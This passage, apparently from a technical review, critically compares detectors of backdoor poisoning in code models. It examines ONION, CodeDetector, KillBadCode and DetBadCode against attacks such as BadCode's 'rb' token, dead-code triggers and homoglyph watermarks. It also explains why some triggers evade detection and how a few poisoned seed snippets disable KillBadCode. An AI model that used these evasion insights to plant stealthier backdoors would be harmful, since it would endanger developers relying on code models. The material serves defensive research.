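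Sun and colleagues compared ONION with their own perplexity detector, and Tsai and colleagues compared it with theirs, DePA. The CodeDetector paper also used ONION as the baseline to beat. Such tests are a useful check on ONION, but the researchers who ran them also had an interest in the results because they were promoting their own methods.

One comes from research on watermarks. The owner of a code model can plant a backdoor on purpose. If a stolen copy turns up later, the owner shows that it responds to the secret trigger. The trigger should be hard to find, because a thief who finds it can remove it. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Generalized and Stealthy Watermarking for Generative Code Models*, criticise an earlier scheme, CoProtector, for inserting fixed words that automated detectors can easily identify. In their example, CoProtector changes `response.text` to `response.protectiontext`.

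Their alternative, CodeGuard, uses a pre-trained model's attention weights to choose an influential name in the code, then replaces a letter with a lookalike from another alphabet, such as a Latin "a" with a Cyrillic one. It spreads the trigger's characters over several positions, with one replacement at each. Li, Zhang and colleagues report that ONION's detection rate for CodeGuard never exceeded 0.078, which they describe as significantly lower than for the earlier watermarks.

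A language model should assign a very low probability to a Cyrillic letter inside an English name, so this result is unexpected. A likely explanation is that deletion does not undo a replacement. If the first "e" in `response` is Cyrillic, deleting it leaves `rsponse`, which is still an odd name, and deleting the whole name leaves the line incomplete. ONION relies on the code becoming normal again once the foreign part is gone. That works for BadCode's suffix, but not for a changed letter or for CodePoisoner, which replaces the original name with the attacker's.

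The low detection rate is also better evidence of ONION's limits than of how well the watermark is hidden, because a simple search for names that mix alphabets would find these letters without a language model. Li, Zhang and colleagues had good reason to hope for a low rate.

Ghannoum and Ghafari (2025), in *Poisoned Source Code Detection in Code Models*, reached a very different result. Their detector, CodeGarrison, classifies code by its embeddings, the lists of numbers with which neural models represent it. They compared it with ONION on samples from four attack methods that rename identifiers or, in one case, also add unused code:

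| Attack method | How it alters the code | ONION's accuracy | CodeGarrison's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAMP | Renames variables and adds unused code, guided by the target model's gradients | 91.1% | 93.1% |
| MHM | Renames identifiers repeatedly, keeping changes according to the model's output | 90.8% | 95.5% |
| ALERT | Chooses new names that a language model considers natural in context | 91.1% | 94.9% |
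| CodeFooler | Substitutes names that can be long or meaningless | 89.3% | 90.3% |

ONION's accuracy here is decent and only slightly lower than its rival's, but this may not mean that it detects poisoned samples well, because accuracy depends on the proportion of samples that are poisoned. If 9% were poisoned, a detector that flagged nothing would be 91% accurate.

The differences between attacks are also suspicious. ALERT tries to choose natural names, while Ghannoum and Ghafari describe CodeFooler's as abnormal and more suspicious to humans. A perplexity detector should find CodeFooler's names much more easily, yet ONION did slightly worse on them. Both attacks were also designed to find changes that mislead a model, so they need not leave one repeated trigger in thousands of samples. The results are therefore little evidence about fixed suffixes or dead statements, and they don't outweigh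 ONION's failure on dead code, which has a clear mechanical cause.

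## CodeDetector: scoring tokens by their effect on a trained model

With CodeDetector, the defender trains a model on the suspect data and looks for tokens that make it give wrong answers. Researchers often compare CodeDetector with perplexity detectors, but it doesn't use a language model of ordinary code or measure how surprising a token is.

Li and colleagues designed CodeDetector because they expected perplexity to catch only crude triggers. An attacker can make a trigger look natural, but it must still affect the model to work. In one of their examples, an attacker replaced a method's name with the ordinary name `ParseFunction`. Deleting this name raised the perplexity, so ONION gave it a low score. CodeDetector gave it a high score because the poisoned model relied on it.

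### Finding the influential tokens

The defender first trains a common type of model, such as a Transformer, on the suspect data. CodeDetector then uses integrated gradients to measure how much each token influences the model's output. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced this method in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017).

A gradient measures how fast the output changes when the input changes slightly. Neural models represent each token as a list of numbers, which can change slightly even though the token's text can't. But the gradient at the actual input can be misleading. If a trigger has already made the model almost certain that the code is "non-defective", weakening the trigger slightly barely changes the output, so the gradient is close to zero.

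Integrated gradients gets around this by starting from a neutral input x′, called the baseline, and moving in a straight line to the actual input x. It averages the gradient along the way. For the i-th number in the input, the score is

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ] dα

Here F is the model's output, such as the probability of the predicted label, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the actual input. A token's score is the sum over the numbers that represent it. The scores of all the tokens add up to F(x) − F(x′), the total change in the output from the baseline to the actual input.

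For example, suppose the trigger is represented by a single number that is 0 at the baseline and 1 in the actual input. The probability of "non-defective" rises steadily from 0 to 1 over the first half of the path and then stays at 1. The slope is 2 in the first half and 0 in the second, so the average slope is 1 and the trigger's score is 1. The ordinary gradient at the actual input is 0.

CodeDetector normalises the scores within each sample and keeps the tokens that score above 0.5. Li and colleagues don't specify how they normalise, which affects how many tokens are kept. Dividing by the highest score in the sample would keep at least one token from every sample. Scaling the scores to add up to 1 would keep at most one, provided none is negative, and would miss a trigger whose influence is spread evenly over 14 tokens.

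### Testing each token

Influential tokens are not necessarily triggers. A defect-detection model may rightly give heavy weight to `strcpy`, a C function that often causes memory errors. The second step therefore checks whether a token does harm.

CodeDetector measures the model's performance p on a test set. It then inserts one influential token wᵢ into every test sample and measures the performance again, which gives pᵢ. The token counts as a trigger if

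(p − pᵢ) / p ≥ t

Li and colleagues tried values of t from 0.1 to 0.5 and chose 0.3, which gave the highest F1 score for detection. A token must therefore reduce the model's performance by at least 30% of its original level.

Whether a real trigger can do that much damage depends on the task. In clone detection, a working trigger makes the model label every pair "non-clone", so it finds no clones and its F1 score falls to zero. In code repair, the trigger makes the model output the attacker's program instead of the correct fix, so the share of exact matches also falls to about zero.

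The rule works less well for defect detection. The models in this study were only about 60% accurate, so a trigger would have to push accuracy down to 42% for the rule to flag it. But if half of the test functions are non-defective, a trigger that makes the model label everything "non-defective" only lowers accuracy to 50%, a relative fall of 17%. The rule would therefore miss a trigger that works every time. Measuring accuracy on the defective functions alone would solve this, because a working trigger would bring it close to zero.

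### The results against ONION and a compiler check

Li and colleagues built five datasets, each with 2% of its samples poisoned by a different attack. Four of the attacks come from their own CodePoisoner. The fifth, BadNet, inserts a word such as `cf` at a random position. They report one pair of figures per attack, so readers can't separate the results by task.

| Attack | What it plants | CodeDetector: precision | CodeDetector: recall | ONION: precision | ONION: recall |
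|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet | A word such as `cf` | 99.5% | 100% | 2.8% | 72.0% |
| Identifier renaming | A name such as `testo_init` | 89.4% | 100% | 2.1% | 56.1% |
| Constant unfolding | An expression such as `(4+6)×2` in place of a number | 86.6% | 100% | 2.2% | 58.2% |
| Dead-code insertion | A statement such as `int ret_val_ = 1726` | 73.5% | 100% | 1.8% | 47.1% |
| Language-model-guided insertion | Different model-written statements in each sample | 37.7% | 40.8% | 0.4% | 10.5% |

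The compiler check was just a parser that flagged code with invalid syntax. It caught every BadNet sample, because a stray `cf` makes the syntax invalid, but it caught none of the other samples.

ONION used CodeGPT as its language model and a threshold of 10, which Li and colleagues tuned on validation data. Flagging every sample would have given a precision of 2%, so most of ONION's precision figures are close to chance. With 2% of samples poisoned, it follows from these figures that ONION flagged between 51% and 53% of the clean samples for every attack. These results are therefore easier to interpret than the erratic false positive rates from Sun and colleagues.

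ONION was well below chance only on the language-model-guided triggers. CodeGPT had generated those triggers, so it unsurprisingly scored them as natural. The extra fluent code also lengthens the function and lowers its overall perplexity. Both changes shrink the deletion scores of the other tokens, which may have pushed many of them below the threshold.

CodeDetector did far better. By the same calculation, its false positive rate was below 1% for the first four attacks and about 1.4% for the last. Its precision was lower for dead code because it found pieces of the trigger instead of the whole statement. For `int testo_init = 0`, it reported `testo` and `init`, which also appeared in some clean samples.

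But two of the precision figures are hard to explain. Li and colleagues found BadNet's triggers in 2.67% of clean samples. If CodeDetector flagged every sample that contained a trigger, its precision would be at most about 43%, yet they report 99.5%. They may have counted `cf` inside longer words such as `cfg` when measuring how common it was. The figure for constant unfolding is also puzzling, because an expression like `(4+6)×2` consists entirely of common tokens. Flagging every function that contains a `6` would surely catch more than 0.3% of clean code.

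CodeDetector was also faster than ONION, taking 1 hour and 8 minutes on the 46,680 samples of the code-repair dataset, compared with 4 hours and 23 minutes. CodeDetector's time probably excludes training the model, which took Yuan and colleagues about a day on the same dataset. The time also depends on how many tokens remain after the first step. With 1,000 tokens and 5,835 test programs, the model has to process 5.8 million altered programs.

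### Triggers that work only as a whole

The second step assumes that one token is enough to activate the backdoor. Sun and colleagues tested this assumption on clone detection with a grammar-generated trigger:

`if (Math.sin(0.52) == -28) throw new Exception("alert")`

They trained a CodeBERT model on data poisoned with the complete statement. They then inserted either the complete statement or one of its tokens into clean data and measured the model's F1 score. Yuan and colleagues reprint the results:

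| What the test data contained | F1 score |
|---|---|
| No trigger | 98.22% |
| One trigger token, 14 versions | 97.19% to 98.36% |
| The complete trigger | 0.00% |

The most damaging single token was `sin`, which lowered the F1 score by about 1%, far below CodeDetector's threshold of 30%. Some tokens raised the score slightly, so the differences look like noise. A threshold low enough to catch `sin` would also flag many harmless tokens as triggers. Sun and colleagues tried other thresholds, but CodeDetector still performed poorly against complex triggers.

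This is strong evidence against CodeDetector, even though it covers only one trigger on one task. The result depends on how a backdoored model responds to single tokens, so a mistake in reimplementing CodeDetector could not have caused it. ONION has a similar weakness with dead code.

The result may be consistent with the 100% recall that Li and colleagues report for dead code. Their example, `int testo_init = 0`, contains a distinctive name, and the model can learn to respond to `testo` alone. The grammar-generated statement has no such token, because `Math`, `sin` and `throw` all appear in ordinary programs. The training data therefore also pairs them with correct labels, and the model has to learn the combination.

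Inserting whole statements instead of single tokens might solve the problem. It could work even when the trigger statement varies from sample to sample, because any statement of the right general shape should activate the backdoor. The defender would still have to find the right statement in the first step, with far more candidates to test.

### The dispute over reproduction

Li and colleagues describe CodeDetector as open source and link to a GitHub repository, but Sun and colleagues state that the code is not open source. Sun and colleagues therefore wrote their own version from the paper's description. They ran into problems and emailed Li and colleagues for help, but had received no reply by the time they published. They left their results out of the paper because the results were poor and Li and colleagues had not verified them, and put them in their own repository instead.

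Both accounts of the code could be true, since the linked repository may not have contained a working implementation. Ghannoum and Ghafari, from a different research group, call ONION the only publicly available state-of-the-art detector. This fits the account from Sun and colleagues, but Ghannoum and Ghafari don't describe trying to obtain CodeDetector. They also claim that CodeDetector is ineffective against attacks that alter a model's embeddings, but they didn't test it.

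Yuan and colleagues repeat the explanation for leaving the results out, but then summarise them. They report a recall of 0% for every attack on defect detection, clone detection and code search, and between 0% and 3.33% on code repair. They conclude that CodeDetector can't recognise complex triggers made of several tokens. But their attacks included BadCode's single-token trigger `rb`, and they write earlier in the paper that CodeDetector can detect single-token triggers.

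Some of the numbers also seem to belong to other methods, probably because of a copying mistake. The highest false positive rate they give for CodeDetector on defect detection, 23.43%, is also the highest for their own detector on that task. The range for code search, from 1.11% to 20.31%, is identical to their detector's range. On code repair, the recall range and the false positive rate of around 3% both match those for spectral signatures.

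Even without these matches, a recall of 0% would be hard to reconcile with a false positive rate of 20%. A detector that flags tokens in a fifth of clean functions should also flag tokens in roughly a fifth of poisoned ones. As with ONION's odd results, the explanation may be that a poisoned sample counted as detected only if the detector flagged the real trigger.

There are still reasons to expect low recall on defect detection and code search. On defect detection, the accuracy rule can miss a perfect trigger, as explained above. Li and colleagues did not test CodeDetector on code search, and the method suits that task badly. If every snippet in the test set contains the trigger, no snippet gains an advantage over the others. BadCode's trigger also works only when the query contains a target word, such as "file", so most searches would be unaffected.

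Neither explanation works for BadCode's `rb` in clone detection. The trigger always worked on that task, so inserting it into every test sample should have lowered the F1 score to about zero. The cause may be how the reimplementation inserted the token, because a model trained on names like `get_credential_rb` may not respond to a separate `rb` elsewhere in the code. Repeating the single-token test with `rb` in both positions would show whether insertion is the cause.

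## KillBadCode: adding up each token's effect over the whole dataset

ONION scores each function separately, so its scores don't reflect whether a slightly odd token in one function also appears in two hundred others. KillBadCode keeps ONION's deletion test but adds up the results for each token over the whole dataset, so a trigger that looks unremarkable in any one function can still have a large total.

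Two comparisons led Sun and colleagues to add up each token's effect over the whole dataset. They trained an n-gram model on clean C functions, then planted either `rb` or a dead statement in them. The planted versions had higher perplexity as a group, but the groups overlapped so much that no cut-off separated them well. In one function, deleting the harmless token `hex` lowered perplexity more than deleting `rb` did. When they summed the changes over all the functions, deleting `rb` gave the larger total drop.

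### From a seed set to a list of ten tokens

The defender needs the suspect dataset and a clean seed set of about 2,000 snippets in the same programming language. KillBadCode then works as follows:

1. Train a 4-gram model on the seed set.
2. Split every suspect snippet into tokens with CodeLlama's tokeniser and compute the snippet's cross-entropy.
3. Delete each token in turn and compute the cross-entropy of what remains. If it has fallen, record the fall. If it has risen, record nothing.
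4. Add up the recorded falls for each distinct token over all snippets.
5. Treat the ten tokens with the largest totals as triggers.
6. Discard every sample that contains at least one of them.

For a token w, the total is

T(w) = Σ max(0, H(s) − H(s without tokenᵢ))

where the sum runs over every position i in every snippet s at which w occurs.

KillBadCode uses CodeLlama's tokeniser but not the large model itself for scoring, so it needs little compute. Training the 4-gram model took Sun and colleagues between 1 and 14 seconds. Scoring can also be quick, because deleting a token changes the 4-gram context of only the next three tokens. The method analyses only code, so it isn't suited to triggers in comments.

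### What a total rewards

The following numbers are invented, but the dataset is the same size as the defect-detection set that Sun and colleagues used. It has 21,854 functions, of which 219 (1%) are poisoned.

| Token | Functions in which deleting it lowers cross-entropy | Average fall, in bits | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The trigger `rb` | 219 | 0.2 | 43.8 |
| `hex`, a harmless but unusual token | 20 | 0.5 | 10 |
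| A common token, such as `len` | 8,000 | 0.01 | 80 |

ONION would give `hex` a higher suspicion score than `rb`. Adding up each token's effect over the whole dataset reverses the order, because the trigger `rb` is repeated across many examples, while most odd names that honest programmers invent appear in only a few files. This repetition is hard for an attacker to avoid because a model needs many examples to learn the trigger.

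The common token outranks both, although its effect is too small to notice in any single function. `rb` would still make a list of ten, but the common token would make KillBadCode discard all 8,000 functions, or 37% of the dataset. If ten such tokens outranked the trigger, KillBadCode would miss the trigger as well.

Ignoring the rises in cross-entropy makes this problem worse. Suppose that deleting `len` also raises cross-entropy by 0.05 bits in another 4,000 functions, where the token fits its surroundings well. Subtracting those rises would lower its total from 80 to −120, and `len` would no longer be a candidate trigger, but KillBadCode leaves the total at 80. Sun and colleagues don't explain this choice or compare it with a signed total. One argument for it is that a trigger such as `rb` can also have legitimate uses, and in a signed total the rises from those uses could offset the drops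 from the planted ones.

The size of the dataset should matter little, because a smaller dataset shrinks every token's total in proportion. Sun and colleagues tested this on code repair with BadCode's fixed token, using datasets that ranged from 1,000 snippets to the whole dataset. Recall was always 100%, and the false positive rate stayed between 1.26% and 1.93%. At 1% poisoning, the smallest dataset would have contained about ten poisoned samples.

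The share of poisoned samples should matter much more. Sun and colleagues raised it from 1% to 50% and again found 100% recall, while the false positive rate went from 1.25% to 6.25%. But they didn't try rates below 1%, where there are fewer triggers to add up. In the invented example, 0.2% poisoning would mean 44 triggers with a total of 8.8, less than the total for `hex`.

An attacker can also split the total among several tokens. BadCode's mixed version rotates among five, so each appears in only about 44 of the 219 poisoned functions. KillBadCode still found every poisoned sample in this test, presumably because all five tokens were on its list. If the attacker used 50 tokens, KillBadCode could list at most ten of them, which would cover about a fifth of the poisoned samples. The attack might also become less effective, since the model would have only four or five examples of each trigger.

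### Twenty tests at 1% poisoning

Sun and colleagues tested five attacks on each of four tasks, and poisoned 1% of the training samples each time:

- For defect detection, they used 21,854 C functions from the Devign dataset, and the attack made the model answer "non-defective".
- For clone detection, they used 90,102 Java samples from BigCloneBench, and the attack made the model answer "non-clone".
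- For code search, they used 251,820 Python samples from CodeSearchNet. The attack targeted queries containing the word "file".
- For code repair, they used 46,680 Java samples from Bugs2Fix. The attack made the model output a short program named `evil`, which shuts down the running application.

Recall was 100% in all 20 tests. The false positive rates were:

| Attack | Defect detection | Clone detection | Code search | Code repair |
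|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadCode (Fixed) | 3.81% | 2.50% | 1.11% | 0.53% |
| BadCode (Mixed) | 5.18% | 11.98% | 1.38% | 1.44% |
| BNC (Fixed) | 3.03% | 2.86% | 3.10% | 1.53% |
| BNC (Grammar) | 14.88% | 12.39% | 4.69% | 2.67% |
| CodePoisoner (Variable) | 23.43% | 15.58% | 20.31% | 3.77% |

KillBadCode's perfect recall in all 20 tests is less surprising for a fixed trigger, because every poisoned sample contains the same token. If that token is on the list, KillBadCode finds every poisoned sample; otherwise it catches them only through unrelated tokens, at about the same rate as it flags clean samples. Recall should therefore be either 100% or close to the false positive rate. The perfect score is more impressive for BNC's grammar-generated statements, because a list of ten tokens had to cover every variant.

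Fourteen of the twenty false positive rates are below 6%, and the other six are above 11%. Five of those six come from the grammar-generated statements and CodePoisoner's replaced names. At a false positive rate of 23.43%, the defender would discard about 5,070 clean functions to remove 219 poisoned ones.

Sun and colleagues' summaries don't quite match these figures. Their abstract gives an average false positive rate of 8.30%, but the 20 entries average 6.8%. They also give 10.07% as the highest rate, but that is the average for defect detection. The lowest entry, 0.53%, may be a mistake for 1.53%, which they report elsewhere for the same test. These discrepancies don't change the overall picture. Repeating the code-repair tests with two other randomly chosen seed sets hardly changed the results. The average false positive rate over the five attacks was 2.19%, 2.47% and 2.44% for the three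 sets.

KillBadCode took 5 minutes for code repair, about 20 for defect detection and clone detection, and 43 for code search. Its speed advantage over older detectors depends on how long those detectors take to train a model on the suspect data. Spectral signatures took 36 minutes on defect detection, less than twice as long as KillBadCode, but almost 25 hours on code repair, 297 times as long.

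The older detectors also found far fewer poisoned samples. Average recall by task ranged from 17% to 55% for activation clustering and from 1% to 26% for spectral signatures. This comparison may be somewhat unfair to spectral signatures. *Signature in Code Backdoor Detection, how far are we?* (2025) observes that existing studies of code reuse the method's settings from image recognition unchanged and then conclude that it performs poorly. Better settings would still have to close a very large gap.

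### How a dead statement gets onto the list

The results for dead code are harder to explain than those for `rb`. In the example that Sun and colleagues used against ONION, deleting any single token of the dead statement raised the function's perplexity. KillBadCode ignores such increases, so that function would have added nothing to any trigger token's total.

Yet some token from the dead statement must have reached the list of ten. For BNC's fixed statement, KillBadCode flagged all the poisoned C functions and only 3.03% of the clean ones, which would be very unlikely if the ten tokens were unrelated to the trigger. So in many functions, at least one token of the statement must have scored above zero.

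The formula for a single deletion, (s − c − H) / (N − 1), shows how this can happen. A token scores above zero if its surprise s exceeds the function's mean H plus c, the surprise that its deletion adds to the other tokens. A token well inside a fixed statement has the same neighbours in every function, so under a 4-gram model its s and c stay the same, and only H and the function's length N vary. If s − c is 4 bits, the token adds to its total in every function with a mean below 4 bits and adds nothing in the others.

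The example function was also unfavourable because it was short. The dead statement made up 14 of its 34 tokens, and those tokens raised H, which lowered their own scores. In a longer function, the statement has less effect on the mean. The tokeniser may also have mattered, because the illustration treats names such as `buffer_end` as single tokens, while KillBadCode uses the smaller pieces produced by CodeLlama's tokeniser.

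Sun and colleagues don't list the ten tokens for each test, so readers can't tell which part of the dead statement KillBadCode flagged. Their recall is the share of poisoned samples that contain any token on the list, so it doesn't measure whether KillBadCode located the trigger. Even when it works perfectly against BadCode's fixed token, at least nine of the ten listed tokens aren't part of the trigger. When the trigger is a dead statement, the defender might learn only that `random` is suspicious and would still have to work out the rest. Tsai and colleagues score how accurately a detector locates dead code, so their results aren't directly comparable with KillBadCode's.

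### Models trained on the cleaned data

A more practical test is to train a model on whatever KillBadCode leaves behind. Sun and colleagues did this with CodeBERT and compared the result with a model trained on clean data. These are their averages over the five attacks:

| Task and measure | Clean data | Poisoned data | Data cleaned by KillBadCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defect detection, attack success rate | 30.82% | 99.24% | 33.53% |
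| Clone detection, attack success rate | 1.61% | 100% | 4.00% |
| Code repair, attack success rate | 0% | 100% | 3.82% |
| Code search, average normalised rank | 47.22 | 5.03 | 55.34 |

For code search, a high rank value means the attack has failed. In all four tasks, the backdoor was gone or nearly gone. The cleaned models also did almost as well on ordinary inputs as models trained on clean data. The biggest loss was in defect detection, where average accuracy was 61.65% instead of 63.50%, and most of that loss was already present before cleaning. Results were similar for StarCoder-1B, a larger model that Sun and colleagues fine-tuned on the cleaned defect-detection data. Its average attack success rate was 57.36%, compared with 57.79% when fine-tuned on clean data and 98.14% on poisoned data.

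One result conflicts with the claim of perfect recall. After cleaning, BadCode's mixed trigger still succeeded in 15.18% of the code-repair tests, while the clean model never produced the attacker's program. If KillBadCode had removed every poisoned sample, the training data would no longer have contained that program, and the model would have been very unlikely to generate a function called `evil` with the exit code 2333. The simplest explanation is that some poisoned samples survived. The other success rates for code repair after cleaning ranged from 0% to 3.19%, and those above zero may have the same cause.

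### Whether a weak model is the better judge

KillBadCode scores code with a model that looks back only three tokens. Sun and colleagues argue that this weakness is useful, and tested the idea by replacing the 4-gram model with two neural ones. The dataset was defect detection, poisoned with BadCode:

| Scoring model | False positive rate | Recall | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-gram model | 3.81% | 100% | 20 minutes |
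| CodeBERT | 65.24% | 59.87% | 6 hours 33 minutes |
| CodeLlama | 92.87% | 100% | 21 hours 18 minutes |

The KillBadCode paper's explanation is that a 4-gram model trained on clean code gives the trigger a very low probability, because the trigger wasn't in its training data and the model uses only a few neighbouring tokens as context. A Transformer can use the rest of the function, so one inserted token affects its predictions less and gets much the same score as a harmless token.

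This may be because BadCode, when it adds `_rb` to a variable's name, has to change every occurrence to keep the program working. A large model can use the first appearance of the odd name to predict the later ones. Deleting `_rb` from a single occurrence would then make the code less consistent and could raise the perplexity. A 4-gram model sees only the three preceding tokens, so it generally can't use earlier occurrences and may give the name a low probability every time.

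But the results for CodeLlama don't fit this explanation very well. If CodeLlama could not distinguish `rb` from harmless tokens, it should have missed the trigger and flagged poisoned and clean functions at similar rates, but it flagged every poisoned function. A list that flags 92.87% of functions at random would catch all 219 poisoned ones only about once in ten million tries. The trigger was therefore probably on CodeLlama's list, along with at least one token that occurs in many ordinary functions. This looks like the case of `len` in the invented example, where a tiny effect adds up over thousands of functions. The way KillBadCode adds up the scores may be as much at fault as the model that produces them.

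CodeBERT missed the trigger, with recall below its false positive rate. The tokeniser may be the cause, because CodeBERT normally uses its own, and even the 4-gram model misses `rb` with that tokeniser. CodeBERT was also trained to fill in gaps using the code on both sides, so its score isn't an ordinary perplexity.

Sun and colleagues support their explanation with average scores for individual tokens. Under the n-gram model, `rb` scored 0.0490 and the next-highest token, `L`, scored only 0.0039. Under CodeBERT, `rb` scored 0.0009, while the highest score was 0.0038, for `Context`. They call these numbers perplexities, but a perplexity can't be below 1, so they are presumably changes in perplexity when a token is deleted. The scores are good evidence that the n-gram model reacts more strongly to the trigger. But `rb` was among CodeBERT's five highest tokens, so it would make a list of the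 top ten if totals followed the same order as averages. The tokens also include `LinearLayout` and `getInstance`, names typical of Java, so the scores probably don't come from the C functions on which CodeBERT failed.

Tsai and colleagues got slightly better results with a weaker model in one of their tests of ONION on dead code. The F1 score for detecting poisoned samples was 0.10 with CodeGPT and 0.05 with the much larger CodeLlama. Accuracy in locating the dead code was 0.26 with CodeGPT and 0.22 with CodeLlama. Both models did badly, so this adds little support for the idea that weaker models work better.

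The safest conclusion is that a 4-gram model works much better than an off-the-shelf neural model inside KillBadCode. It isn't clear that the 4-gram model's weakness is the reason, because it also learned from a small set of trusted snippets that could come from the same source as the suspect code, while the neural models were pre-trained on other data. Fine-tuning CodeLlama on the same 2,000 snippets or training a 4-gram model on a far larger corpus would help separate these effects.

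A 4-gram model trained on only 2,000 snippets will assign low probability to a huge number of harmless names. Adding up each token's effect over the whole dataset makes this tolerable, because most of those names are too rare to build up a large total. The same model would probably work poorly in ONION, which doesn't pool scores this way.

### The tokeniser and other settings

Sun and colleagues varied n, the length of the sequences in the language model, and k, the number of tokens on the list. As n rose from 2 to 6, recall levelled off while the false positive rate fluctuated, and n = 4 gave the best combination of the two. As k rose from 5 to 25, recall stopped improving at k = 10, and longer lists only increased the amount of clean code discarded.

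The choice of tokeniser had a much larger effect. On defect detection, replacing CodeLlama's tokeniser with CodeBERT's gave these results:

| Attack | Recall with CodeLlama's tokeniser | Recall with CodeBERT's tokeniser | False positive rate with CodeBERT's tokeniser |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadCode (Fixed) | 100% | 11.81% | 15.83% |
| BadCode (Mixed) | 100% | 9.66% | 15.53% |
| BNC (Fixed) | 100% | 8.31% | 14.62% |
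| BNC (Grammar) | 100% | 5.71% | 14.53% |
| CodePoisoner (Variable) | 100% | 6.38% | 12.14% |
| Average | 100% | 8.37% | 14.53% |

Recall was below the false positive rate for every attack, so none of the triggers can have been on the lists. Sun and colleagues attribute this to CodeBERT's tokeniser splitting code into larger pieces, which can hide a small trigger. This makes sense for BadCode because, if the tokeniser joins `rb` to the letters before it, the trigger becomes part of a different token in almost every function, and its total effect is split among those tokens.

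This explanation is weaker for BNC's fixed dead statement, which consists of whole words, numbers and symbols. Any given tokeniser should split the statement's interior the same way each time, and larger pieces should, if anything, make its parts easier to recognise. Something else must have kept these parts off the list, perhaps harmless tokens with larger totals. Listing the top ten tokens and showing how the two tokenisers split each trigger would settle the question.

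This sensitivity is a practical problem because a defender can't check whether they chose well. With an unsuitable tokeniser, KillBadCode still produces ten tokens and discards about 15% of the samples, so the result looks much like a successful cleaning. Sun and colleagues could see which settings worked because they had planted the triggers. They also chose the settings on the same kinds of attack used for the main results, so performance on an unfamiliar attack could be worse.

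### A few poisoned snippets in the seed set

The method depends above all on a clean seed set, which doesn't need to be very large. In the code-repair tests, recall rose and the false positive rate fell as the seed set grew, but neither improved much beyond 2,000 snippets.

The seed snippets don't have to come from the same source as the suspect data either. On clone detection, the false positive rate was 2.50% with seed code from the same dataset and 3.81% with Java code from another dataset, and recall was 100% both times. The attack was reportedly BadCode's mixed trigger, but the main results give 2.50% for the fixed trigger. The result is encouraging, given that Hindle and colleagues found code from other projects harder to predict. But the test was fairly mild, because both seed sets came from established research datasets in the same language. Sun and colleagues also suggest that a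 language model could write the seed code, which could then differ much more from the suspect code.

Contamination is far more serious. In their follow-up, Yuan and colleagues put samples poisoned with BadCode's fixed token into the seed set for code repair:

| Share of the seed set that was poisoned | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 0.53% |
| 0.5% | 0.11% | 0.09% |
| 1% | 0.21% | 0.28% |

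In a seed set of 2,000 snippets, 0.5% is ten snippets. With those ten, KillBadCode flagged poisoned samples at about the same rate as clean ones, so `rb` must have dropped off the list. The lower false positive rate also suggests that most of the earlier false positives were clean snippets that contained `rb`.

Ten snippets can do so much damage because most names are rare. A token that appears in one snippet out of 200 is common for an identifier, so the model starts to assign it a higher probability. Suppose a function has 100 tokens with a mean surprise of 5 bits. With a clean seed set, `rb` has a surprise of 16 bits and makes its neighbours harder to predict by 2 bits in total, so deleting it lowers the cross-entropy by (16 + 2 − 5) / 99, or about 0.13 bits. With a contaminated seed set, `rb` has a surprise of only 8 bits. The model has also learned what tends to follow `rb`, so deleting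 it now makes the neighbours harder to predict by 3 bits. The cross-entropy then falls by (8 − 3 − 5) / 99, which is zero. KillBadCode records no drop for this function, and the same can happen in every other poisoned function.

A defender therefore can't use a random sample of the suspect data as the seed set. If 1% of the dataset is poisoned, about 20 of 2,000 randomly chosen snippets will be poisoned, twice as many as it took to disable the detector. The poisoned snippets must contain the same trigger to have this effect, since another attacker's trigger in the seed set shouldn't make `rb` look more normal.

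Yuan and colleagues propose three remedies, which they describe as practical mitigations and not guarantees:

- **Using well-known benchmarks.** The defender takes the seed code from widely checked datasets, then inspects some of it by hand or filters it by perplexity.
- **Comparing subsets.** The defender splits the seed set, trains a separate model on each part and compares the lists of suspicious tokens. Parts that give very different lists are left out.
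- **Growing the seed set gradually.** The defender starts with a small set of verified snippets, uses it to check other code, and adds the samples that repeatedly come out as benign.

Spot checks alone are unlikely to be enough. If ten of 2,000 snippets are poisoned, a reviewer who inspects 100 has about a 60% chance of seeing none of them, and might not recognise `_rb` as a trigger even after seeing it. Filtering by perplexity needs a trustworthy model, which the seed set was meant to provide.

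Comparing subsets works best if most of the poisoned snippets are in a few of them. If ten poisoned snippets are spread evenly over ten subsets, every model learns `rb` as an ordinary token and the lists look alike. Each subset would also have only 200 snippets, well below the number at which performance levelled off.

Growing the set gradually seems the most promising of the three, because a person can realistically verify a small starting set. But if a few poisoned samples pass the check and enter the seed set, their trigger looks more natural in the next round, so more poisoned samples pass. Code written before the attacker could have been active might be a simpler source, if the defender can trust its date.

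### Tests outside the original study

No outside group seems to have repeated these experiments. Sun and colleagues have published their code and data, so replication should be possible. The backdoor that survived in code repair would be a good place to start.

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) ran KillBadCode again in *Securing Code Understanding*, but their team included seven of KillBadCode's nine authors. They were also studying a different problem, "natural backdoors", which are combinations of tokens that mislead a model even though nobody poisoned its training data. These can arise when a token happens to appear mostly with one label. The team searched trained models for such triggers, then tested whether cleaning the training data with KillBadCode made them less effective.

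The results for defect detection were mixed. The success rate of the natural triggers rose from 37.7% to 43.6% for CodeBERT, but fell from 6.4% to 4.3% for CodeT5 and from 68.1% to 62.5% for UniXcoder. This was to be expected, because the training data contained no planted tokens for KillBadCode to find, and misleading combinations of ordinary tokens need not have high perplexity.

The experiment is more informative about whether cleaning an unpoisoned dataset harms the models trained on it. KillBadCode always lists ten tokens, so it would have discarded some of this clean training data. Accuracy on defect detection still rose from 61.3% to 64.6% for CodeBERT and from 60.4% to 65.5% for CodeT5, and fell only from 65.6% to 64.9% for UniXcoder.

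## False alarms on legitimate code and DetBadCode's filters

KillBadCode caught every poisoned sample in its 20 main tests, so those results differ only in how much clean code it discarded. DetBadCode, by Yuan and colleagues, tries to reduce this loss. It keeps KillBadCode's scoring and adds two filters that check the suspicious tokens before the defender discards any code.

### Precision when poison is rare

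KillBadCode had a false positive rate of 14.88% on defect detection with BNC's grammar-generated dead code. At 1% poisoning, it discards about 3,220 of the 21,635 clean functions in Devign's training set along with all 219 poisoned ones. Its precision is therefore about 6%, but Sun and colleagues report 85.12%.

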